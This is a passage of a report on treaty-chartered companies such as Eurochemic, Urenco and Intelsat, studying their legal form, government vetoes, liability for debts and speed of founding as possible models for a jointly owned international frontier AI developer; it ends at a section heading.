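# Treaty-chartered companies such as Intelsat, Urenco and Eurochemic as templates for an international AI project

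## What a treaty-chartered company is and why it is proposed for AI

A treaty-chartered company is a business that several governments create through a treaty or similar intergovernmental agreement. Like an ordinary company, it has shareholders, a management board and customers, but the founding governments usually keep a veto over some of its decisions. Governments have used the form since the mid-twentieth century for satellite communications, uranium enrichment, nuclear fuel reprocessing, rocket launches and airlines.

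Some researchers now propose a treaty-chartered company for a jointly owned project to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), for instance, suggests Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite network in the 1960s. Earlier writers on the subject mostly looked to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, or to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

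### The three marks

A company is treaty-chartered in the full sense if states found it by agreement, shareholders supply its capital, and customers pay for its product.

Eurochemic, a company set up to treat spent nuclear fuel at Mol in Belgium, had all three on paper. Twelve governments signed its founding convention in Paris on 20 December 1957, and a thirteenth country joined later. The Austrian parliament (Nationalrat) printed the text as *Übereinkommen über die Gründung der Europäischen Gesellschaft für die chemische Aufarbeitung bestrahlter* (1959). The company's capital was 20 million units of account, a European bookkeeping currency with each unit equal to one US dollar, divided into 400 shares. West Germany and the French atomic energy commission took 68 shares each, and Portugal's nuclear board took six. Eurochemic was to process fuel from its members' reactors "under economic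 conditions", so it had to find paying work.

A contribution to an organization's budget is gone once the organization spends it, but a shareholder still owns a fixed part of the company, may be able to sell that part, and can expect a return if the business does well.

Urenco, which enriches uranium under a treaty between Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, is the clearest example of a treaty-chartered company with income from customers. According to S&P Global Ratings (2026), its 2025 revenue was €2.09 billion, and the British and Dutch governments each hold a third of its shares, with the German utilities RWE and E.ON holding the rest. Urenco valued its order book at €21.3 billion at the end of 2025, with deliveries running into the 2040s. Customers can also be owners, as at Intelsat, whose members invested capital, paid for the satellite capacity they used, and received a return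 on their investment.

International lawyers class treaty-chartered companies as a type of "joint international enterprise". *The Law Applicable to Joint International State or Quasi-State Enterprises* (Institut de Droit International, 1985) defines this as an enterprise that is distinct from its owners and in which two or more states or state-controlled bodies dominate the capital. It must act for purposes of general economic interest, mainly through private-law procedures such as contracts. Such an enterprise may be founded by a treaty, a decision of an international organization or an act under national law, and treaty-chartered companies are those whose founding rests on an agreement between states. The Institut gave up on a full set of rules for joint international enterprises because they varied too much.

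Three similar kinds of organization each lack some feature of a treaty-chartered company. CERN was founded by a convention, but it has no shareholders. Its member states fund it through annual contributions, and their delegates approve its budget. A national state-owned firm such as Rosatom, Russia's nuclear corporation, has customers, but its sole owner, the state, can reorganize or close it without foreign approval. A private joint venture such as ArianeGroup, which the aerospace firms Airbus and Safran own equally, rests on a contract between its partners. Governments may regulate it or buy from it, but they did not create it by treaty.

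The line between treaty-chartered companies and international organizations is not always clear. Intelsat was formally an international organization with states as members, but it belongs with the companies because it ran its finances like one, with investment shares, user charges and votes weighted by use.

### The main cases

| Company | Founding date | Owners | Product | Fate | Fit with the three marks |
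|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurochemic | Convention signed 1957, in force 1959 | Governments, public bodies and firms from 13 countries | Reprocessing of spent fuel | Reprocessing ended in 1975; the company went on to manage its waste | Close, but too little paying work |
| Intelsat | Interim agreements 1964, definitive agreements in force 1973 | Member states or their telecommunications bodies; the US share was the largest | Satellite capacity | Privatization in 2001 | Close, though in form an international organization |
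| Urenco | Treaty signed 1970, in force 1971 | Britain, the Netherlands and German utilities, a third each | Uranium enrichment | Still operating | Full |
| Eurodif | 1973 | France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran, through national bodies | Uranium enrichment, mainly for its owners | Original plant closed in 2012 | Loose: French law was its basis |
| Arianespace | 1980 | At first the French space agency and European aerospace firms and banks; ArianeGroup now has control | Satellite launches | Still operating | Loose: a French company with intergovernmental backing |
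| Scandinavian Airlines System | 1946 | National airlines of Denmark, Norway and Sweden | Air transport | Still flying, under different owners | Loose: the airlines made the founding agreement |
| East African Airways | 1946, under a regional treaty from 1967 | Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania | Air transport | Collapse in 1977 | Close only after 1967 |
| Air Afrique | 1961 | Eleven African states and a French partner | Air transport | Liquidation in 2002 | Full |

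This report includes the loose cases because their owners faced the same problems of money, control and exit. Arianespace, for example, is a company under French law. European governments supported it through declarations in which they agreed, among other things, to back the Ariane rocket, but the declarations did not create the company.

Eurodif fits the treaty-chartered model less closely. *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), by an expert group that the International Atomic Energy Agency convened, gives Eurodif as its example of a multinational plant founded on national legislation. The group pointed out that this basis is weak because, without a binding international agreement, a state can repeal or change its own law. Partners in such a company depend more on the host country's goodwill than partners in a company like Urenco.

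### What the companies make, and what an AI company would make

A communications satellite relays telephone, television or data signals from one ground station to another. Intelsat's satellites were geostationary, meaning that each circled the Earth once a day and so stayed above the same point on the equator. The main alternative in the early 1960s was a fleet of lower satellites that moved across the sky. According to Forethought, this would have required more satellites and much more expensive ground stations, which would have kept poorer countries out. Arianespace sells the rocket launches that put satellites into orbit.

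Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium to around 3.5 per cent in ordinary reactor fuel. Urenco uses gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas rapidly so that the heavier atoms drift towards the wall and the slightly enriched gas near the centre passes to the next machine. Eurodif's first plant instead pumped the gas through porous membranes, which takes over a thousand stages and a great deal of electricity. Both methods can also produce weapon-grade uranium, customarily enriched to roughly 93 per cent. The IAEA group noted that fuel at 3.5 per cent has already had six-tenths of the separation work that weapon-grade uranium needs. Governments therefore guard centrifuge designs closely.

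In reprocessing, chemists dissolve used nuclear fuel and separate the unburned uranium and the plutonium formed in the reactor from the radioactive waste. Plutonium can be used in new fuel or in bombs, so a reprocessing plant raises the same suspicion as an enrichment plant.

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. A developer trains such a model on large clusters of specialized chips, feeding it text and other data and adjusting its internal numbers step by step to improve its outputs. The final numbers are called the model weights. Training is very expensive, but the weights can be copied cheaply, and anyone who obtains them and has enough chips to run them has the model. Developers keep the most valuable weights on their own computers and sell access to the model by subscription or by usage.

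An AI company could easily meet the test of having paying customers. Ownership is harder to secure, because an employee or an intruder could carry off a model's weights on a few storage drives, while no shareholder can do that with a satellite or an enrichment plant. Joint owners of an AI developer would have to agree on who may hold the weights as well as who may use the product.

### Why states might share an AI developer

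Cost was the main reason for Urenco. According to the IAEA group, its British, Dutch and German shareholders could each have secured a supply for their own power programmes by developing centrifuges alone, but at an uncompetitive price. The three governments also believed that joint oversight would stop the technology from spreading. Both motives apply to frontier AI, since few countries could pay for a leading developer alone and many would worry about who else obtained the technology.

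Forethought adds reasons specific to the United States and its allies. The United States leads in AI but depends on the Taiwanese firm TSMC for advanced chips and on the Dutch firm ASML for machines that chip factories need. A shared project could give American developers better access to allied talent and resources, and make their lead more acceptable abroad. The allies would get access to the technology and a say in how it develops. A bargain is also easier to strike when the gains are very large, because even a small share is worth having.

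There are serious reasons to doubt that this model would work for AI. AI has more important military uses than communications satellites had, so the leading country may refuse to share it. Governments paid for much of the early satellite research and the American government controlled the rockets, whereas private companies build the leading AI models and own nearly all the chips. States would have to buy into an existing industry, compete with it or compel it to cooperate. Forethought concedes these differences and leaves open whether a multilateral AI project is desirable.

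### Three kinds of speed

States that want a joint project could set up an ordinary intergovernmental organization, but the usual argument for a company is that it decides faster. Delegates in an intergovernmental council speak for their governments and need instructions from their capitals whenever a new question comes up. If the decision involves spending, a finance ministry or a parliament may also have to agree. A company's board can act within the company's purpose without asking governments first. It has its own budget, from share capital and sales, and can judge what to produce from its customers' orders. On this view, a joint AI developer with a board, its own money and paying customers could keep pace with private competitors in a way that a council of delegates could not.

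Each part of that argument can fail. Under the Eurochemic convention, representatives of the member governments had to agree unanimously before the company could build a new plant, process fuel from a non-member country or extend its own life. Decisions that managers may not take without the governments' consent are called reserved matters, and a long list of them involves the delegates in running the company again. Eurochemic's separate budget did not make it independent either. Seidl-Hohenveldern (1987) recounts in *Corporations in and under International Law* that its managers at one point saw no option except to wind the company up. The member states ordered them to continue for political reasons. After long negotiations, the states kept the company from bankruptcy by paying in more than their shares required.

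Urenco is better evidence for the claim. A committee of the three governments handles security, technology transfer, the suitability of customers and the location of major plants, and leaves commercial viability to the managers and shareholders. The IAEA group judged that this division of responsibilities had "never disrupted" the company's industrial work, but it did not measure how quickly decisions were made or compare Urenco with an intergovernmental body doing the same job.

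"Faster" also covers at least three different things, and a company may be quick at one of them and slow at another.

The speed of founding is the time from a firm decision to seek a joint venture until the venture can hire and spend. American law committed the United States to a global satellite system in August 1962, and the first Intelsat agreements followed in August 1964. Eurochemic took about three years. A European council formed the study group in July 1956, and the convention came into force on 27 July 1959, the date given in Eurochemic's *Activity Report 1981* (1982). For Urenco, only the final step, ratification, is easy to date. It took a little over 16 months, from March 1970 to July 1971, according to the entry for the *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands, the Federal Republic of Germany* (1970) in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database. The company form does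 little to explain a quick founding, because governments still have to negotiate and usually ratify the text. Forethought attributes Intelsat's fast start to American urgency, a small group of negotiators and the decision to settle the permanent terms later, all of which an intergovernmental organization could also have had.

Speed of operation is how quickly the company, once it exists, can hire staff, place contracts, set prices and sign up customers. The argument for a company is most plausible here, because governments most readily leave these decisions to managers. Even so, a company whose board has full authority can fall behind schedule. Eurochemic's founders promised a plant before 1961, and it opened in 1966, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *History of the Eurochemic Company, 1956-1990* (1996).

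The speed of change is how quickly the owners can alter the company's strategy or capital, such as by adopting a new technology, raising more money, admitting a shareholder or rewriting the voting rules. Such decisions shift power and costs between the owners, so the owners tend to refer them back to their governments. Intelsat's members opened talks on their permanent agreements in February 1969, and the new terms took effect in February 1973. That four-year delay was workable for satellite technology, but a frontier AI developer may need to multiply its spending on chips, or change who may use its strongest model, several times in the same period.

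## Choosing the legal form: treaty, national company law, or both

Governments that found a company together must decide which legal system it will belong to. An ordinary company operates under the law of one country, which supplies rules on shareholders' rights, tax, lawsuits and bankruptcy, so its founders need not write their own. Governments may be wary of relying on that law because the host country can change it. The legal form also affects who pays the company's debts if it runs out of money. Creditors took that question to court after two international bodies collapsed, the International Tin Council and the Arab Organization for Industrialization, and got different answers.

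The IAEA group listed three possible bases for a multinational plant: an international agreement alone, as at Eurochemic; national legislation, as at Eurodif; and a combination of the two, as at Urenco. It saw little practical difference between an agreement alone and a combination, because states normally have to pass legislation to carry out an agreement. The difference grows when the agreement is vague and leaves more to national law.

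### A national company, with or without a treaty

Eurodif was a French company, so French law filled the gaps in its statutes (articles of association). Shareholders in a national company can change its statutes by the majorities that the host country's law requires. By default, the company pays the host's taxes, can sue and be sued in the host's courts, and goes through the ordinary insolvency procedure if it fails. Lenders and suppliers already know these rules, and the founders can register the company without waiting for a dozen parliaments to approve a treaty.

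Besides the host's freedom to change its law, the IAEA group saw a problem with enforcing that law abroad. A host state could legally require every foreign customer of its enrichment plant to promise not to enrich uranium elsewhere, but it could not enforce this abroad unless the other government consented or the customer had assets in the host country. Contracts do not fully solve this, since they bind only the companies that sign them, not their governments.

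In the combined form, governments use a treaty for the promises that only states can make, and ordinary companies run the business. Urenco's parent is an English company, and its founding treaty, the Treaty of Almelo, controls its technology. National law covers Urenco's taxes, lawsuits and any insolvency. The shareholders can change the company's internal rules within the treaty's limits, but changing the treaty itself requires the governments' agreement.

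A national company can also acquire treaty status after its founding. Under the treaty that created Euratom, the European atomic energy community, a company can apply to become a "joint undertaking", which may bring tax and other advantages. SENA, a Franco-Belgian venture set up as a French company to build a power station of about 200 megawatts at Chooz in the Ardennes, applied for 25 years of this status and received it in 1961.

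### Eurochemic's Convention and Statutes

Eurochemic's founders wrote a Convention of 21 articles between the governments and Statutes of 35 articles for the company. The Belgian government laid both before its parliament in the Chambre des Représentants' *Projet de loi portant approbation de la Convention relative à la Constitution* (1958). Under article 2 of the Convention, Belgian law applied only where these two texts did not depart from it. The IAEA group's label, an international agreement "alone", is a little misleading, because Eurochemic was a joint stock company to which national law also applied.

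The rules were easier to change because they were split between the Convention and the Statutes. To amend the Convention, the governments would have had to negotiate and ratify a new agreement. The shareholders could amend the Statutes without another parliamentary vote, as long as the Special Group, a committee of the member governments' representatives, approved.

Parliaments had to vote at the start. The Conseil d'État, which advises the Belgian government on draft laws, gave four reasons why this Convention needed parliament's assent: it cost the treasury money, it could bind individual Belgians (for example, by allowing the expropriation of their land), it granted immunities and privileges, and it took precedence over ordinary company law.

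However, no single slow parliament except Belgium's could hold up the project. The Convention took effect once governments accounting for at least 80 per cent of the capital, including Belgium's, had ratified it. The list of ratifications in the *Convention on the Constitution of the European Company for the Chemical Processing* (1959) names ten countries, which together had 324 of the 400 shares, or 81 per cent. Italy and Sweden were not yet on the list.

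Articles 6 to 10 protected Eurochemic from its host, Belgium. The authorities could not requisition, expropriate or confiscate its property. It paid no direct taxes in Belgium and no customs duty on equipment, but its staff's salaries were not exempt from tax. It could hire qualified people from any member country, and Belgium could not use immigration rules to keep them out except on grounds such as public security or health.

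The main tax and customs exemptions ran for five years, and only a unanimous Special Group could extend them. The Belgian government told the Chambre des Représentants that privileges made sense only while such ventures were experimental, and that the time limit would avoid harming similar businesses that had no such privileges.

Eurochemic had no general immunity from lawsuits. A creditor who won in court could seize some of its assets, but not the plant or the materials it needed for its work. Officials could also enter the site to enforce court decisions and the rules on public health and accidents.

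Each share carried one vote in Eurochemic's general assembly, and each of the 15 directors had one vote on the board. Any shareholder or group of shareholders with 5 per cent of the shares was entitled to a board seat. The Swedish government's bill on the Convention, Kungl. Maj:t (1958), says the negotiators split half the capital equally between the countries, to reflect the commercial plant, and the other half in proportion to national product, to reflect the research and training. They cannot have applied this formula strictly, because an equal split of half the shares would have given every country at least 16, and Portugal got six.

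For the decisions that governments cared about most, the company needed the Special Group's consent as well as its own vote:

| Decision | Vote inside the company | Vote in the Special Group |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint directors, approve the accounts | Majority of the shares present | None |
| Set the ceiling for borrowing | Two-thirds of the capital | None |
| Change the company's purpose, seat, board composition or voting rules | Two-thirds of the capital | Unanimity |
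| Change other parts of the Statutes | Two-thirds of the capital | Three-quarters |
| Raise capital in a way that alters the members' percentages | Two-thirds of the capital | Three-quarters |
| Build a new plant, or process fuel from a non-member country | Two-thirds of the directors voting | Unanimity |
| Extend the company's life beyond 15 years | Two-thirds of the capital | Unanimity |
| Dissolve the company | Two-thirds of the capital | None |

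The governments had to agree unanimously for the company to continue after its first 15 years, but shareholders with two-thirds of the capital could dissolve it without asking the Special Group. This mattered little at Eurochemic, because the founding shareholders were nearly all governments or public bodies, but it would matter more in a company with large private owners.

Article 13 of the Convention gave the governments another way to intervene in the company. Any director or shareholder could take a dispute over the processing of members' fuel, the use of research funds or the sharing of results directly to the Special Group, which could bind the company by a three-quarters vote. Under article 26 of the Statutes, shareholders received the company's research results and could obtain non-exclusive licences for its patents.

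A government could leave the Eurochemic Convention after 15 years if neither it nor its nationals still held shares. Belgium could not leave as long as the company had its seat or a plant there. According to Eurochemic, the Dutch government withdrew from the company in 1975 and the Turkish government in 1980.

The founders gave much less thought to insolvency. Under article 31 of the Statutes, liquidators would pay the debts, repay the shares and divide whatever was left. Neither document covered a shortfall or the shareholders' liability for the company's debts. Belgian law presumably filled this gap, and shareholders in a joint stock company normally risk only what they have agreed to pay for their shares.

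The company also had little financial margin. According to Kungl. Maj:t, its capital of 20 million dollars was to cover 12 million for construction, 7 million in net running costs up to 1964 and a reserve of 1 million. Any further losses would need other funding.

Article 32 left the most lasting liability, the radioactive waste, to a future agreement with the host. That agreement provided for the transfer of the site and defined the company's remaining obligations. It took effect only in October 1978, years after reprocessing had ended.

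### Eurofima and the Bank for International Settlements

European governments created Eurofima, a company in Basel, Switzerland, by a convention of 1955 to finance railway carriages and locomotives, with the national railways as shareholders. As at Eurochemic, the convention and statutes take precedence, and the host country's law covers whatever they leave out. Eurofima's founders were more careful about debts than Eurochemic's. Each government guarantees its own railway's obligations to the company, and the shareholders also guarantee the company's financing contracts up to a limit based on their shareholding. Lenders therefore know in advance how far the members guarantee the company's debts.

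The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, was founded in 1930 with a charter under Swiss law. Switzerland promised in a treaty not to change that charter without the other signatories' consent. This addresses the worry that a host country will rewrite the rules, while keeping the company form.

In 2001 the Bank for International Settlements forced its private shareholders to sell it their shares for 16,000 Swiss francs each. Some of them challenged this before an arbitral tribunal in The Hague, which treated the bank as an international organization and judged the case mainly by international law. The tribunal upheld the buyout but raised the price to nearly 24,000 francs a share.

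### What kind of legal person is it?

Jurists have never agreed on how to classify these bodies. Wolfgang Friedmann called them "international public corporations" in a 1943 article. He modelled them on the national public corporation, which is owned by the state but run by professional managers, and thought states could use this form for joint economic tasks. Angelo Piero Sereni, in his 1959 lectures at the Hague Academy of International Law, approached international economic institutions through national law. Seidl-Hohenveldern used the term "common inter-state enterprises" and distinguished them from intergovernmental organizations because the enterprises do business rather than exercise public authority.

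These labels reflect a disagreement about where the company's legal existence comes from. If it comes from the treaty, the host country cannot abolish the company by changing its own law, and a judge who finds a gap should look first to the treaty and to general principles of law. If it comes from national law, the treaty is only a promise between governments about how they will treat the company, and a supplier or employee has the usual remedies in the usual courts. Eurochemic fits neither view perfectly, since its Convention gave it legal personality but relied on Belgian law for everything the founders had left out.

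The disagreement has the largest financial consequences when the company cannot pay its debts. Seidl-Hohenveldern and the Dutch scholar Henry Schermers argued that states which trade through a joint body remain liable for its debts unless they have clearly limited their liability. Otherwise, governments could avoid liability for commercial risks by acting jointly. The opposing argument is that a separate legal person owes its own debts, and creditors who want more protection can ask for a guarantee. A practical objection to members' liability is that governments that might have to pay for every mistake would want to approve every decision, and the body would lose its intended independence.

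### The Tin Council's default

The International Tin Council was an intergovernmental organization in London with no shareholders, but it traded on a large scale. Its members, 23 states and the European Economic Community, used it to support the price of tin by buying metal when the price fell. On 24 October 1985 it announced that it could no longer meet its commitments. It owed metal brokers and banks hundreds of millions of pounds.

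Some creditors asked an English court to wind up the council as if it were a company. The judge refused because he did not believe that Parliament had meant company law to apply to an organization of states. Creditors also sued the members, arguing that they had traded jointly under a collective name, that the council had acted as their agent, or that international law made members liable when an organization defaulted.

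The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected all three arguments in October 1989. British legislation from 1972 had given the council the legal capacities of a corporation, so the council alone was party to its contracts. The judges saw no convincing evidence of an international rule that made members pay. They added that English courts could not enforce rights arising from a treaty that Parliament had not made part of domestic law.

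The legal question was closer than this result suggests, as one of the three Court of Appeal judges had found the members liable. In 1990 the members still paid £182.5 million to settle the remaining claims, well short of what the creditors had demanded.

### Westland and the Arab Organization for Industrialization

Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates founded the Arab Organization for Industrialization by treaty in 1975 to build up an arms industry. In 1978 the organization set up the Arab British Helicopter Company with Westland, a British manufacturer. After Egypt made peace with Israel the following year, the other three states declared the organization liquidated, but Egypt passed laws to keep it going. Westland lost the business and took the organization, the helicopter company and all four states to arbitration in Geneva.

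None of the four member states of the Arab Organization for Industrialization had signed its contract with Westland. But in the *Interim Award Regarding Jurisdiction* (1984), the arbitrators decided that the states had agreed, through the organization's founding treaty, to arbitrate. The states had placed the organization outside their national laws, so no company law limited their liability, and the treaty did not exclude it. The arbitrators therefore treated them rather like partners in a general partnership, who are liable for the firm's debts. According to *Westland Helicopters Ltd v Arab Organization for Industrialization* (2016), this was the first case in which an arbitral tribunal had to decide whether states could be responsible for an international organization's wrongful acts.

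Egypt challenged the award in the Swiss courts and won. *Arab Organization for Industrialization and others v Westland Helicopters Ltd* (2016) discusses the final ruling, which the Swiss Federal Supreme Court gave on 19 July 1988. The court considered the organization legally independent of its founders. Ministers from the four states sat on its highest committee, but this did not mean that its officials bound those states whenever they signed a contract.

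The arbitration continued against the others. The Independent reported that the tribunal ordered the organization, the helicopter company, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to pay Westland £385 million in damages for the organization's collapse, more than twice Westland's stock market value. The fourth member state owed nothing, although it had belonged to the organization on the same terms as the other three.

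Westland then had to find assets. In the English case *Westland Helicopters Ltd v Arab Organisation for Industrialisation*, it turned the award into a court judgment and obtained provisional orders against six London banks. A body from Egypt intervened, claiming to be the same organization, or its successor, under Egyptian law. According to the ICLR report of the case (1995), the court had to ask whether an organization that three of its four members had declared defunct could survive through the fourth member's legislation. The Egyptian side argued that the other states' breach of the founding treaty justified its laws. The judge held that an English court could not rule on that dispute.

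Legal opinion has since moved closer to the House of Lords' view. In 1995 the Institut de Droit International concluded that no general rule makes states liable for an organization's debts merely because they are members. The United Nations' International Law Commission took a similar position in 2011, with exceptions for a state that accepted responsibility or led the injured party to rely on it. Those exceptions could cover a government that publicly vouches for a joint company while the company is borrowing.

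### The choice as a drafter meets it

A treaty gives the company the most independence from its host country. It can rule out confiscation and special taxes, open the labour market to foreign staff, and stop the host from leaving the project and keeping the plant. But the founders have to foresee far more, and mistakes in the treaty itself are slow to correct. Immunities also deprive outsiders of legal remedies. Eurochemic's founders limited this problem by keeping the company open to lawsuits and letting safety officials in, and most later drafters would do well to do the same.

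A national company largely reverses these advantages and drawbacks. Its owners can adapt it quickly, and courts, creditors and regulators can hold it to account, but foreign shareholders have to trust the host country. A promise like Switzerland's to the Bank for International Settlements reduces that risk, but not by much if the host is powerful enough to break the promise and accept the consequences.

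Combining a treaty with a company under national law looks best for most purposes, provided that the treaty stays short. The treaty should contain the promises that only states can give, such as protection from seizure and control over sensitive technology, and should name the national law that fills the gaps. The rest can go into statutes that the shareholders and a committee of governments can amend without new ratifications. The founders still have to decide which changes need unanimity. Eurochemic is a poor model for a frontier AI company in this respect, because its rule that every member must approve a new plant could give each member a veto over a new data centre. Its rule that shareholders receive research results would also need rewriting, or members might use it to claim the model weights.

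Whatever the form, the founding text should state what the members owe if the company fails, because Westland and the Tin Council's creditors spent years in legal proceedings over that omission. Limited liability is reasonable towards banks and suppliers, who can study the terms and charge more or ask for a guarantee. It is harder to defend towards people who might be injured by an accident at a reprocessing plant or by a dangerous AI system. They have no contract with the company, so the members would have to provide for them in advance, through compulsory insurance or a guarantee from the members themselves.

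## Starting before the permanent terms are agreed: Intelsat from 1961 to 1973

Unlike Eurochemic's founders, Intelsat's began work before agreeing on permanent rules. They signed interim agreements, started launching satellites, and left the permanent terms, called the definitive agreements, to a later conference. The interim agreements were negotiated quickly, but the definitive ones took four years, and the United States lost much of its control under them.

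### Why the United States chose to share

In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space. Two days later President John F. Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Vice-President Lyndon Johnson recommended a moon landing and a global communications satellite system, and on 25 May Kennedy committed the country to both in a speech to Congress.

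Forethought argues that the United States had the money and technology to build the system alone but shared it for political reasons. The United States trailed the Soviet Union in crewed spaceflight but led in communications satellites. A system open to all countries would improve its standing abroad, especially in poorer countries that might otherwise turn to the Soviet Union or stay dependent on their former colonial rulers.

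The government also wanted to act before AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the United States. In summer 1960 AT&T told the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, that it planned its own global satellite system. Its medium-altitude satellites were closer to ready than geostationary ones and could probably have linked America and Europe sooner. But most telephone traffic ran between those two regions, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve other regions. AT&T was also used to negotiating directly with foreign governments, and the State Department did not want a company to handle such a sensitive matter.

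In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with William Gilbert Carter* (1985), Carter, who worked on the negotiations at the State Department, said that ground stations for AT&T's lower-orbit satellites would have been very expensive. Each needed one antenna to follow the satellite in use, a second to pick up the next one as it rose, and possibly a third as a spare. No country with only a few calls a day could justify that expense. Carter thought some European telephone authorities liked the design because the expense would keep calls to and from the south passing through London and Paris.

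The claim that the United States could have acted alone needs qualifying, because an international telephone call requires the cooperation of the country at the other end. Some American officials wanted to build the system first and let other countries use it later. Carter thought the system would never have covered its costs without European traffic. This gave the Europeans some bargaining power even though they had no rockets.

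### COMSAT's two jobs

The Defense Department wanted a private owner for the American part of the system, while the State and Justice Departments preferred a public one. Opponents of private ownership held up the bill in the Senate for weeks before Congress settled on a compromise in the Communications Satellite Act of August 1962. The act provided for the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company under government supervision. COMSAT (1978) dates the company's formation to 1 February 1963.

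Telecommunications companies were to hold half of COMSAT's shares and the general public the other half. Each group had six seats on the board, and the President appointed three more directors. In June 1964 the company raised $200 million by selling shares at $20 each. Joseph Pelton, a former COMSAT and Intelsat official, explains in *Commercial Space* (2025), a special issue of the space-history journal *Quest*, that the company had chosen this sum to fund a large fleet of satellites in lower orbits. Three geostationary satellites could cover the world for much less, so COMSAT had spare cash for years. According to Carter, the share issue was partly a negotiating tactic, since COMSAT could tell the British that it did not need their money.

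Under the 1964 agreements COMSAT was the American signatory, investing and voting on behalf of the United States, with an initial share of 61 per cent. It also managed the whole system. It drew up budgets, recommended satellite types, selected contractors and ran the satellites, and the other members helped to pay for these services. A committee of the larger investors set policy and approved major decisions, but its chairman, John Johnson, was a COMSAT vice-president.

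Members soon saw a conflict of interest. Quest describes how NASA, the American space agency, offered to pay for a slightly improved satellite for communicating with its crewed missions. The Swiss representative, Reinhold Steiner, objected that this would delay a much larger satellite that more European countries could use. After a heated debate, Johnson persuaded the committee to build NASA's satellite, Intelsat II, first.

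COMSAT's relations with its own government were also tense, because the 1962 act left it unclear who should negotiate abroad. Shortly before a drafting session in London in June 1964, COMSAT's chairman, Leo Welch, refused to send anyone unless a COMSAT official led the delegation. The State Department was then reviewing the company's share prospectus. Department officials telephoned Welch and read out a comment they proposed to send to the securities regulator, which said that COMSAT was refusing to continue the talks and that there was therefore no prospect of an international agreement. Welch gave in, and from then on government officials spoke for the delegation on political questions and COMSAT officials on commercial ones.

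### How the founders saved time

Carter recalled that when Congress passed the act, "there really was no plan at all" for the international side. Within weeks, Britain and Canada asked for talks, and they met with the United States in Washington in October 1962.

The Americans kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, where every country would have had one vote and Carter feared the talks would turn into a debating society. They dealt first with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia, whose traffic would make the system pay. They deliberately waited until June 1964 to meet a Soviet delegation in Geneva. *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, a State Department volume of declassified papers, includes the advice of the department's legal adviser, Abram Chayes, to wait until June, when the talks with Europe would be far enough along to make "the risks of Soviet participation" minimal.

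The European governments also insisted on bargaining as a bloc, which reduced the number of negotiating parties. Forethought lists this among the reasons agreement came quickly and thinks it was, on balance, better for the United States than separate talks with each country. The State Department papers show that COMSAT disagreed at the time. In early March 1964 Chayes, with COMSAT's approval, proposed informal bilateral meetings. The Europeans' spokesman, the Italian diplomat Egidio Ortona, replied that they were "determined to negotiate in common". Chayes reported that they were irritated, and the Americans dropped the idea.

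In spring 1964 the Defense Department and COMSAT were working on a deal to share the satellites with the American armed forces. It could have reserved half the system for American government use. The European governments called it a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part in such a system. Chet Holifield, who chaired a congressional subcommittee, complained that the plan was also delaying the military, because the Defense Department had been ready to build its own satellites but had held back since October 1963 to explore the joint scheme. The military eventually built separate systems. Partners in an AI company could not separate civilian and military uses so easily, because the same model may be able to serve both.

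The negotiators split the deal into two texts, both printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Governments signed the main agreement as its parties. Each government, or a telecommunications body it chose, signed the Special Agreement on money, contracts and operations. Carter believed this prevented a damaging fight between diplomats and telephone officials, since each group had its own document to negotiate and sign.

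The main agreement needed only two governments to enter into force, so it took effect on 20 August 1964, the day it opened for signature. Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) lists 15 signatories, 11 of them with immediate legal effect. Other governments could apply the agreement provisionally while they completed their approval procedures, as Belgium and Brazil did. Eurochemic's convention, by contrast, took 19 months to enter into force.

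COMSAT ordered its satellite while the governments were still negotiating. It was an improved version of Syncom, a geostationary satellite that Hughes Aircraft, a Californian manufacturer, had built under a NASA contract of 1961. The second Syncom had worked in orbit in July 1963. Under the Special Agreement, members recognized COMSAT's existing contracts as continuing obligations of the joint system, exempted them from the new tendering rules and agreed to pay their share of what COMSAT had already spent. Each member's first instalment was due within four weeks of joining.

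The satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit on 6 April 1965, less than eight months after the signing. It could carry 240 telephone circuits across the Atlantic, more than any cable of the time. But it is weak evidence that a shared organization can move fast, because one company had ordered the satellite before the organization existed and NASA had paid for the earlier design.

Global coverage is a better test of the joint system. The founders had aimed for late 1967, according to the first article of their agreement, but coverage became global in 1969, five years after the founding. Intelsat II, NASA's satellite, had come first, and the launch of the first Intelsat III failed in 1968. Forethought treats the 1969 achievement as a success, and a delay of a year or two was modest for such new technology.

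### Buying from the best bidder

The 1964 agreement required the committee and COMSAT to seek the best equipment at the best price. They were to spread contracts among the member countries, in rough proportion to investment, only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. This was a weak form of geographic return, the practice of giving each country's industry work in proportion to what that country pays. COMSAT therefore did not have to find work for every member's industry before building anything.

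COMSAT normally had to invite bids from firms that the members had put forward. For contracts above $125,000, the committee could set conditions for the invitation, and above $500,000 the contract needed its approval. COMSAT's contracts were at a fixed price, under which the manufacturer normally bears the cost of an overrun, whereas American defence contractors usually recovered their costs plus a fee.

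In the early years, large American firms won most of the main satellite work. The Europeans had hoped that membership would build their own space industries, so the procurement rule, though efficient, gave them a reason to want different terms.

Forethought lists "free access to all inventions, technical data and information" among the benefits of membership. The text in the UK Foreign Office edition is narrower. Contracts were normally to give members free use of inventions that arose directly from the work, but only for Intelsat's satellites and related equipment. Rocket technology was excluded. If a contractor built its existing inventions into the work, members could expect to use them only as far as necessary and on "fair and reasonable terms". For contracts placed before August 1964, COMSAT promised only its best efforts to obtain similar rights. An AI company could similarly let members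 use its product without giving them every technique behind it.

### The bill for postponement

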